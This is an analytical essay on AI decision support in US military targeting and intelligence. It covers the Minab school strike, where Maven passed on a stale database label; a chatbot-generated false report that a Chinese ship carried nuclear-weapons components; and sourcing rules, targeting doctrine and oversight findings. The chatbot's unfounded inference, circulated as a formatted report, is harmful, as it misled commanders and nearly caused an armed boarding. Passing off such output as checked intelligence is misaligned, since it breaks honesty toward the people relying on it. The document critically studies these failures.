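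Independent corroboration would have required at least one other input to contain separate information about what the building was used for. Most inputs to a theatre-wide system contain nothing about a particular building. Others may repeat the official record, which is circular reporting even if every copy is accurate. For example, a map symbol, a target list and a planning screen may all show the same label from the same database.

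The school's location made the building harder to identify. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise-missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. Radio signals or military vehicles nearby would have been about as likely whether the building held sailors or schoolchildren, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1, however many sensors detected them. A picture of a playground or the analyst's note would have been far more informative, but the note was in a system outside the official database.

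The absence of an alert from Maven could not make up for this, because it was no evidence that a record was current unless the software was looking for stale records. Staff who believed that Maven was checking would have treated every target it did not flag as slightly better supported, even though nothing had tested it.

Maven also shortened the time in which someone might have noticed an error. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and explaining how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this in several minutes. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Centcom had chosen many of the targets beforehand, so this rate does not show how quickly they were reviewed. But officials said the demand for such a large opening attack also reduced the time for finalising them.

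If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each target's label with the latest picture, checking 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. A proper update takes much longer. When the Pentagon set out in 2017 to renew several thousand outdated target records on North Korea with new satellite images and other intelligence, the most important ones alone took more than a year. Analysts making the quick comparison might well have spotted a school with a football pitch, but they would have missed a military building that had been converted to another use and still looked the same.

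### How much of the blame belongs to the software

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, and that users of such tools often expect things the contract doesn't promise. Nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that Maven malfunctioned when it passed on the wrong label it had received.

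People had several opportunities to correct the school's label, both before and after the site reached Maven. The building had been through repeated human reviews. A proposed target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before a strike, and commanders remained responsible for the decision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts. It remains unclear whether Centcom put the school through target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence.

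The Decoder also repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets for the first day. Those reports don't establish that Claude proposed the school. The mistake was in the official record before any software ranked the site, and a planner with a paper list from the same database could have made the same error.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing harm to civilians. Bloomberg's sources said the teams were cut by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. According to Straight Arrow News's summary, ProPublica reported a similar cut from about 200 people and said Centcom refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

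No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine, though not compulsory, and included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. A review would have been close to an independent check, because the team would have examined who lived, worked or studied nearby rather than whether the site fitted the plan. But officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the school. If the team had taken its map from the same database, it might have repeated the same label.

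On this evidence, AI was probably not the main cause. A connected database, a second look at the old pictures or a decision to act on the warnings might each have prevented the strike without any change to Maven. The software let staff prepare targets faster, and some relied on it in place of a check that nobody was making. Unlike the experiments on deference, an inquiry into one strike has no comparison group, so "over-reliance on AI" is the investigators' interpretation of what the staff told them.

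### Palantir's new checks and the UN's finding

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is an improvement, but outsiders cannot judge how large it is without knowing how many bad records the functions missed and how many good ones they flagged.

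Whether Maven's new functions would have flagged the school depends on which records they can access. A program that only checks the official record against itself would have found nothing wrong in Minab, except perhaps that the record was old. One that could also access the 2019 note might have flagged the site at once. The new functions could also do harm if staff assume that Maven now catches every error, since some were already relying on a check that did not exist.

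Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing the military's target records with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person. The Pentagon announced a similar project in June. The public sites would provide a source outside those records that could contradict them. Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a missile store as a school, but if a person made the final decision, a false label would only lead to a closer look.

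The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do this before striking the school, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, though this standard is lower than a criminal court's. The Pentagon has declined to comment. The finding on verification doesn't depend on what Maven did or what staff expected of it, because a check was feasible with or without AI. The school operated openly, and commercial satellite images had shown the changes for years.

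### The number of dead

The published death tolls range from just over 150 to nearly 200. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), published the same day, reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, including about 120 children, but its later articles give more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

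Several of these figures are minimums, so "more than 150" and "at least 175" can both be true. Iran's figures and Amnesty's can't both be complete, because Iran's count of dead children is higher than Amnesty's total death toll. Amnesty and Bloomberg nearly agree on the number of children killed, though they may have used some of the same lists. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the research group spent months going through open sources to record the victims' names and ages. The Associated Press used that work in its investigation of a strike that killed more than 100 schoolchildren. The safest statement is that the attack killed more than 150 people, about 120 or more of them children.

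### Unnamed officials and an unpublished inquiry

In March the White House said that the Pentagon would release a full report on the Iran school strike, according to Amnesty International USA. The general in charge of the inquiry, who came from outside Centcom, submitted his findings in April, and Centcom has held them since. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October) reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest, although the investigation was officially still open. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also includes a call for its release.

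There was no sign of publication after the elections. On 22 November The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon had still not stated the causes of the strike, according to a Russian summary, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six* reports that Democrats plan wide-ranging investigations of the war when they take control of Congress in January. Those investigations may obtain the unpublished material.

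The military also held back a second inquiry that could have tested the first. After a notable strike, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally review all available intelligence on what happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's sources as saying that nobody had ordered such a review for Minab as of early July. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a similar review contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency is also responsible for the databases that held the wrong label, so its review would not have been entirely independent either.

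Until the report appears, the evidence for some parts of the story is much stronger than for others. Anyone can buy the satellite images and see the fence. The 2019 note is known only through unnamed people, but two news organisations separately reported that an analyst had noticed the change. An inquiry could also establish whether the dated entry exists in the computer system. The claims about who ignored a warning or trusted Maven too much are weaker. They depend on a few people's accounts of what others knew and thought, and these sources may want to protect a commander, an agency or themselves. Bloomberg and CNN may also have spoken to some of the same officials, in which case their reports corroborate each other less than they seem to.

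The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg reported that staff expected the software to flag stale intelligence and that nobody noticed the error about the school. CNN reported that the systems did flag stale records and that senior commanders overrode the warnings. Both could be true if the warnings were in the databases but did not appear on the Maven screens staff used, or if commanders saw them and more junior staff did not. The first would be a fault in how the systems were connected, while the second would be a decision to skip a requested check. Neither account makes clear which happened, or whether the school's own entry carried a warning.

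## AI-written intelligence and the false report about a Chinese ship

At Minab, the wrong label was in the official records before any software handled it, but in another case from the same war, a chatbot appears to have introduced the error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. The intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces nearly boarded the ship because of it.

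### From a manifest to a boarding party

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* both retell CNN's account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear-weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

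The military moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the intelligence more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

The analyst had the first and easiest chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest. That might have taken a few minutes, but it would not always settle the matter, because vacuum pumps are used in both food packing and uranium enrichment, and a smuggler would be unlikely to declare weapons parts. The analyst could then have asked a specialist in nuclear equipment or found out who had ordered the goods. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, nobody has disclosed what checks took place before the report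 went out, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

It also matters who chose the material. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot a mix of intercepts and open sources. In most other accounts, the chatbot combined them. An analyst who had chosen the intercepts would at least have known which ones to reread. If the chatbot fetched them from a database, the analyst may never have seen them.

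Ships very rarely carry nuclear-weapons components, so the base rate should have counted against the claim. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries them, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. Only about one in 11 flagged ships would then be carrying them. But if an earlier tip had raised the chance for this ship to one in 100, the same flag would be about 91% likely to be right. The accounts of the episode don't include the analyst's reason for asking about this ship.

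### Two types of source joined by one inference

Intercepts and open sources tend to fail in different ways, so a report that draws on both looks well supported. They would have corroborated each other if an intercept and a public record had independently pointed to weapons components. But a chatbot can also combine sources that don't mention weapons. For example, an intercept might show who was due to receive the goods, and a company website might show that the recipient once supplied a nuclear research institute. Even if both facts were true, the claim that the ship was carrying weapons components would be the chatbot's inference.

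If two independent witnesses are each right nine times in ten and both report weapons components, the probability that the components are there rises from 50% to almost 99%. But if an argument needs two separate facts to be true, and each is 90% certain, there is only an 81% chance that both are. If the inference from them is also right nine times in ten, the chance that the whole argument holds falls to 73%. Each further source that the argument depends on lowers that chance again, because it could also be wrong.

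An analyst can tell the two cases apart by setting aside one source and checking whether the other supports the claim on its own. Curveball's reports would have passed this test because he did say that Iraq had mobile laboratories, even though he was lying. The ship report might have failed it, because if the chatbot misread the cargo, there may have been no source for the claim about nuclear weapons. The intercepts are still secret, however, so we can't rule out that one of them contained something misleading.

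### How the standard format hid the report's origin

Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of CNN's article, describes the finished report as the kind of document that military officials trust. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate.

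Their trust had some basis. Until recently, somebody had to know the format and take the time to follow it, so a properly laid-out report was modest evidence of care. Suppose that 90% of careful reports used to follow the format correctly, compared with 45% of careless ones. Correct formatting would then have doubled the odds that a report was careful. Once AI can format every report correctly, the layout no longer changes those odds, but readers may keep relying on it for years.

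The second use of AI removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious of the finding, which was already false. Having a language model arrange a finding in the right order is fairly harmless when the finding is sound. A pasted chatbot answer would probably have prompted someone to ask where it came from. The manifest's own description of the goods, printed next to the claim, might also have raised questions, unless the way the United States had obtained the manifest was too sensitive to reveal.

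### What caught the error

The officials who stopped the operation compared the report with the intelligence behind it. This exposed the mistake because it arose when the intelligence was processed. The same check would not have exposed a forged manifest or a staged telephone call. The episode therefore supports reading the inputs more than it supports seeking an independent source, although a photograph of the cargo being loaded might also have exposed the error.

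Searching the ship would have independently checked the claim about what was on board, but boarding it would have been very dangerous. A shipping record or an inquiry to the port of departure could have tested the same claim without sending armed men aboard a Chinese ship.

The published accounts don't make clear why officials checked the intelligence or what they noticed first. If someone always rereads the underlying intelligence before a boarding, the procedure worked, though late. But if one officer happened to feel uneasy, the next false report may get through. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the plan went ahead until officials found out that AI had generated the claim. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that officials reviewed the original data, found inconsistencies about the cargo, and discovered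 the chatbot's mistake during that review. Labeling the finding as AI-generated could have alerted officials much earlier if Engadget has the order right, but might have helped less than an instruction to read the evidence if Perfil does.

Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) concludes that human judgement is indispensable. People stopped the operation, but a person had also accepted the chatbot's answer, and others had sent up aircraft because of it. As with the bomber crews in 1980, the early steps were reversible, which gave officials time to find the error.

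### One story in many versions

News outlets around the world carried the story. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credits CNN and its four anonymous sources, and the Indian, Israeli, Romanian and Argentine versions do the same in some form. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) also relies on CNN, adding comments from a Chinese academic but no confirmation from Beijing. Several hundred such articles would still count as one source. This is the least deceptive form of circular reporting, because the outlets state openly where the story came from.

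Repetition also changed the story.

| Detail | Closest retellings of CNN | Altered or added version |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged cargo | Components of a nuclear weapons programme | Nuclear arms (TechRadar) |
| Destination | Not given | Iran (Townhall) |
| Who found the error | Officials | A Special Operations Command analyst (Townhall) |
| Who said "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source | Two sources (The Indian Express, TechRadar) |
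| What the ship did afterwards | Not given | Continued its voyage (The Maritime Executive) |

The two quotations show how easily one witness can be mistaken for two. In a social media post that Townhall reproduces, Cohen attributes both remarks to the same person. Anyone who read only The Indian Express would think that two people had separately described how serious the incident was.

Some parts of CNN's story come from only one or two of its four sources. Israel National News reports that all four described the move to intercept the ship, two described the preparations to board, two said that aircraft were airborne, and one called the intelligence report entirely false. It does not say how many sources made the most important claim, that the chatbot caused the error. The four may have been involved in different ways, or they may all have heard about the incident at the same briefing, which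 would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

The sources may also have had reasons to talk. An official who dislikes the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI would want the story out, and a command embarrassed by a careless analyst might prefer to blame a chatbot. In the story's favor, the account is specific, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. A department that was promoting AI had good reason to deny a false story about it, so its silence is slight evidence that the story is true, though armed forces often say nothing about operations whether or not a report is accurate.

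Three Democratic senators took up the case within days. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give their inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the facts. The senators' letter shows that they took CNN's report seriously, but it doesn't confirm the report, even though Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. It cites "a public report", refers to a "potential" AI hallucination and adds no evidence of its own. No official confirmation, denial or finding appears to have followed.

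The ship's name, the date of the incident, the actual cargo and which chatbot was used all remain unknown. With the name and date, outsiders could look for the ship in public tracking data and for unusual military flights nearby. Those records would be independent of CNN's sources, but they could confirm only the attempted interception, not its cause. Investigators would need the analyst's exchanges with the chatbot and the documents it used to establish the cause.

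### How the CIA and the Pentagon use language models

The CIA disclosed its first AI-generated report the same spring. Defense One reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects officers eventually to run teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. According to Semafor, the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years, and both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024.

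It is more useful to ask what the people involved in producing a report read than to count them. In the Chinese ship case, a person asked the question, accepted the answer and distributed the result without catching the error. Semafor's description of the CIA report as written without human involvement sounds more alarming. But if an experienced officer checked each claim in a machine-written draft against its source, the product would probably be safer than a report whose human author never opened the intercepts.

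The Pentagon has made language models much more widely available. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a platform called GenAI.mil around the end of 2025. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the Pentagon as saying that the platform can carry out research, format documents and analyse images and video. The analyst used AI for roughly the first two, but it isn't clear whether the tool was GenAI.mil. In January 2026 Hegseth followed the launch with a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every classification level.

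More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to department figures cited by TechRadar. That is about 15 to 75 prompts each, so many people probably used it less than once a week. But if there were 30 million prompts and only one in a million led to a seriously false report, there would have been 30 such reports in those five months.

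A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". If so, an analyst who checks a commercial chatbot's answer on an official system may be asking the same model twice.

### What a label could have told the commanders

According to Breaking Defense, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels its machine-made products and distinguishes those a machine interpreted from those it merely distributed. A similar distinction would have suited the ship report, in which AI both identified the cargo, the whole basis for the operation, and arranged the text.

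A label saying only that AI had helped with a report would soon mean very little. Suppose an office sends out 1,000 reports, and AI formats 800 of them and also supplies a central finding in 50 of those. If a reviewer needs half an hour to compare a report with its evidence, checking all 800 would take 400 hours. If a separate label marked the 50 reports with an AI-supplied finding, checking those would take 25 hours. A commander who saw that label would also know to ask who had confirmed the finding and from what evidence.

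The geospatial agency can label AI-generated work more easily than a special operations staff can. When an agency's own software turns images into finished products, it can attach the label automatically. An analyst who copies an answer from a chatbot has to disclose it, and the analysts least likely to check an answer may also be the least likely to mention the chatbot. An official platform could record which passages it generated, but it would miss text generated through a private account.

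An AI label can also do harm if readers discount everything that carries it. They might then disregard a correct warning that AI found in a thousand pages of intercepts.

### Measured benefits and uncounted errors

Agencies adopt these tools because they expect faster and better analysis, but published measurements of either are scarce. Fortune (2024) describes an operation from well before the boom in generative AI, in which a Silicon Valley firm collected and analysed unclassified data on illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Its results far exceeded human-only analysis. This counts in AI's favour, since traffickers leave traces in more records than people can read, but it is less informative about language models that write assessments. To judge even the fentanyl work, we would need to know how many leads there were and how many turned out to be right.

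The evidence on errors is no better. One of CNN's sources said that the false report about the ship was not an isolated case in the intelligence community, but the retellings don't include the number of cases. Some experienced officials, including supporters of AI, told CNN that the tools put analysts under pressure to publish faster. Several sources thought that young analysts were particularly inclined to trust the tools. They may be right, although in the West Point experiment participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

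Speed can be worth having even if it brings more errors, depending on how the analyst uses the time saved. If a report takes four hours to write by hand and 2% of reports contain a serious error, an analyst working eight hours a day would write two reports daily and make a serious error about every 25 days. If a chatbot cuts the time to one hour but raises the error rate to 4%, the analyst would write eight reports a day and make a serious error about every three days, but would also produce nearly four times as many sound reports.

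If the analyst instead spends an extra hour reading the evidence behind each report, and this catches three-quarters of the errors, they produce four reports a day, with a serious error every 25 days. That is twice the original output with no more false reports. These figures are invented, but an agency could get real ones by testing analysts with and without a chatbot on past cases with known outcomes, and recording their time and mistakes.

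It would also have to keep measuring once the tools were in use, since models and habits change. For an October 2026 report, the GAO, the congressional audit office, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including software for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in real operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment.

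## Rules for checking machine output, and whether they are followed

American intelligence analysts worked under written rules about sourcing long before chatbots could draft reports. Armed forces have procedures for confirming targets, and the laws of war also oblige them to verify targets. But few of these rules require anyone to look for evidence that a machine has not already used.

### What analysts must tell their readers

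The two main American rules are Intelligence Community Directives 203, on analytic standards, and 206, on sourcing, whose main texts date from January 2015. Under Directive 203, analysts must describe how good their sources are, keep what a source reported apart from what they infer from it, explain their uncertainty and consider other explanations. The description of each source should cover its access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception.

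Directive 203 also assigns fixed probability ranges to words of likelihood, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. Analysts' confidence in a judgement depends on the quality of the evidence. If they state it, they must do so in a separate sentence from the likelihood, because readers might otherwise take "high confidence" to mean "high probability".

Under Directive 206, analysts cite the reports behind a finished product so that readers can trace a claim to its origin. A short statement of the overall strength of the evidence and the most important sources is only "strongly encouraged". This is unfortunate, because without that statement a reader may not learn, for example, that twelve citations all lead to one informant.

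Neither directive sets a minimum number of sources or requires them to be independent. An analyst who disclosed that a judgement depended on one source nobody had met would comply with both. The omission is reasonable because some important reports never get a second source, and leaders still need to hear them.

The citation rule can work for AI if the citations lead to the original reports rather than to a model's summary of them. Separating information from inference is harder, because analysts know which of their own sentences are guesses but may have to reread the reports to find the guesses in a generated summary.

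### Vetting and validating targets

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2016) set out two separate checks on targets in an instruction called *Target Development Standards*. The first, vetting, covers whether the intelligence is accurate. Intelligence agencies review the target's description, location, function and importance, and staff record their votes in an electronic folder. The second, validation, covers whether striking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

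Every candidate target must go through validation, but vetting is "not required to engage a target". The instruction recommends vetting for riskier cases, such as targets in cities and "dual-use" sites that serve both civilians and armed forces. A target can therefore pass validation based on a description that no other agency has examined. If that description mistakes a school for a naval barracks, a lawyer can apply the law correctly to the description and still advise that the building is a lawful target.

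Vetting can bring in outside evidence, because each agency may hold reports that the targeting staff never saw. But if the agencies only reread the folder and check the same official database, five votes might provide little more evidence than one. The instruction describes vetting partly as a way to share the risk of a strike with the intelligence agencies, which gives a commander a reason to ask for votes even if they add no new information.

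Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the manual's guidelines for citing sources that show a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons store and not a general store. Staff must also keep target records up to date, which they plainly failed to do in the case of the Minab school. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the manual's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

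Checks are less thorough for targets that appear during an operation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), in their joint targeting doctrine, defined positive identification as identification from a target's observed characteristics, for instance by sight, electronic signals or friend-or-foe equipment. The definition doesn't require more than one of these. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find, identify, strike and assess a target by itself, with a much shorter approval process. If images from its camera led to a misidentification, the same camera could also supply the evidence that the strike had hit the right target.

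Under the same doctrine, intelligence agencies should get a chance to raise their concerns again before a strike, especially if considerable time has passed since the target was validated. The Joint Staff replaced this edition of the doctrine in September 2024, so details may have changed.

### Why the rules on autonomous weapons leave out decision support

The Pentagon's best-known rule on AI and force is Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected. A decision-support system is neither, because it does not fire a weapon. An operator who picks the top name from a machine's ranked list has still "selected" the target, and the directive does not cover how the machine ranked the names.

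Policymakers have paid little attention to decision support because a human still makes the choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call the assumption behind this gap flawed because the system shapes the options before the human sees them. They propose extending the directive so that one named person is accountable for each engagement, operators review every machine-generated target at each stage, lawyers review the systems, and the military keeps logs and readable records of the machine's reasoning.

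These changes would be useful, but none of them requires a second source. An accountable officer could review a target at every stage and read all of the machine's reasoning without learning that the original report was false.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example shows how easily this could happen. Their imagined system merges intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into one ranked list, with sources and confidence levels. That is much better than a bare name, but the system has already used three types of evidence, so for corroboration the analyst would have to look elsewhere or judge each of the three separately. Requiring vetting of machine-proposed targets in risky places might close more of the gap than rewriting a directive about weapons.

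### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

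When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. It added that commanders have to base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. On this reading, a commander who is under fire and has only one sensor may lawfully act on it alone, but has to do more when there is a week to decide and a satellite available.

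AI may therefore make the duty more demanding. If software can find the latest picture of a building in seconds, it is hard to argue that checking it was not feasible. Lawyers have written a great deal about how certain a commander must be before attacking, but Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, thinks they have paid far less attention to the analysis behind the decision.

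The ICRC's recommendations go further than the treaty's words. The ICRC wants output that users can cross-check, and it holds that humans must make the legal judgement themselves and be able in practice to disregard the system. It also warns that when a tool combines several steps of analysis, each of which used to involve people, the user may be left with a single decision about whether to trust the result. The ICRC offers these recommendations as measures that states could adopt, and they are not binding.

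The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, isn't binding either. It calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A state could meet that commitment with a training course, although experiments give only mixed support for training as a remedy. The declaration has no equivalent commitment to seek a second source.

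British targeting doctrine divides the decision between two advisers, according to War on the Rocks. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead, since a lawful strike may still wreck a ceasefire or split a coalition. Both advisers need someone else to have already established what the target is.

Allies may follow different rules in the same operation. In NATO's joint targeting doctrine, the United States notes that it defines a target more narrowly than the alliance does, and it reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

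### From a flag on a warehouse to a recorded judgement

In a hypothetical case, software flags a warehouse in a port town as a rocket store, with a score of 0.91. To check this properly, the analyst, who has a day to report, first opens the record and traces each item behind the flag to its origin.

| Item behind the flag | Where it came from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image of long crates on two trucks | A camera | One source |
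| Label reading "rocket transporter" | Software that read the same image | Nothing new |
| Agent's report that a militia uses the building | A port worker who talked to the agent | One source |
| Allied service's report of the same thing | Probably the same port worker | Nothing the analyst can rely on |
| Database entry, "suspected military storage" | The same agent's earlier report | Nothing new |

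The five items come from just two sources, a camera and a port worker. The analyst also asks the port worker's handler what the worker saw. If the worker had inferred everything from the same crates the camera recorded, harmless cargo could explain both reports. The handler replies that the worker saw armed men at the gate and never mentioned crates, so the analyst keeps both sources.

The analyst then roughly estimates that one warehouse in 50 in this district holds rockets. Long crates appear about eight times as often at rocket stores as at other warehouses, and a report like the port worker's is about five times as likely if it is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 49 by 8 and by 5 gives 40 to 49, or about 45%. If the analyst had counted all five items as independent, with the copies as strong as the originals, the answer would have been over 99%.

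The software has already used both sources, so the analyst looks for a different type of collection. Voss describes a blurry image leading to a request for electronic intelligence on the same coordinates. In this case, the analyst requests phone locations from an archive that isn't connected to the platform and finds that a phone belonging to the militia's supply officer was at the warehouse on two nights. New evidence has to be traced in the same way, and the phone number came from a captured notebook, not from the agent. The analyst judges the phone's presence ten times as likely if the warehouse stores rockets as if it doesn't, which raises the probability that it does to 89%.

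The analyst then looks for evidence on the other side by asking who else might want long crates. Customs records show that an irrigation company at this address imports steel pipe in six-metre lengths. The company could be a cover or could share the building, but the record is perhaps two and a half times as likely if the warehouse is ordinary. That brings the probability down to 77%, and the analyst writes:

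> The warehouse is likely a rocket store (about 77%). The judgement depends on one satellite image, one port worker whom we know only through an agent, and the location of one phone. A pipe importer at the same address could explain the crates. Nobody has seen inside. A photograph of a delivery would remove much of the doubt. We did not count the software's flag as evidence.

The figures are uncertain. If only one warehouse in 200 held rockets, the same evidence would give a 45% probability that this one did. When the estimates are written down, a colleague can challenge the one that matters most, which is not possible with only the software's score of 0.91.

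The record also doesn't settle whether to strike. Voss gives the reverse example too, in which signals from a weapons radar prompt a request for images, which show a large apartment complex nearby. An apartment block beside the warehouse wouldn't change the 77%, but it would make a mistaken strike far more harmful. The warehouse won't move, so there is little harm in waiting for the photograph.

### What the oversight reports found

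It is hard to tell whether staff work like this in practice, because inspectors have mostly examined the offices and policies meant to support checking. The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 concerned the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and include verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction, according to an NPR article republished by KJZZ. Officials for four of the ten projects surveyed said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

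The office responsible for promoting the tenets was understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four parts of the department told the GAO that during this gap they had run into problems that closer collaboration could have eased.

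The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but by 22 October it had done neither. GAO's 2023 recommendation that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce was also still open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

The department had, however, completed 35 of the 64 efforts, and most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the failures are. The empty posts are a bad sign, but even full staffing wouldn't prove that analysts were opening the original images.

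The DoD Inspector General (2026) reviewed something closer to targeting, the department's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. In February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but by the end of September it had finished none. The defence secretary had received two proposals to cut the programme that February. He announced no decision, but staff left, funding stopped and the steering committee no longer met.

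One objective was to reduce mistaken identification and the biases that lead to it. The Army had reopened a school for "red teams", which challenge a plan from outside and whose job includes preventing misidentification, but it then stopped funding the instructors. The Joint Staff replied that it was exploring replacement courses with a university.

The plan also called for standard terms for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff added such terms to its doctrine, but the inspector general objected that doctrine is "official advice only and not directive". The Joint Staff also had not set how confident the intelligence must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. It answered that the plan had asked only for common wording. Even if that is right, two commands could see the same 77% for the warehouse and disagree about whether it was enough. A separate advisory from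 the DoD Inspector General, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, addresses the wording but is classified.

The best evidence of compliance is a 2021 finding by the DoD Inspector General that US Central Command had followed joint doctrine and its own procedures when preparing strikes, though its records of civilian casualties needed improvement. But the inspectors finished that assessment in November 2019, well before the command was using AI to help prepare a thousand strikes in a day. A staff can also follow the doctrine fully without vetting a target, because vetting is optional. The Inspector General has since opened a review of whether forces under US Southern Command followed the six-phase targeting cycle.

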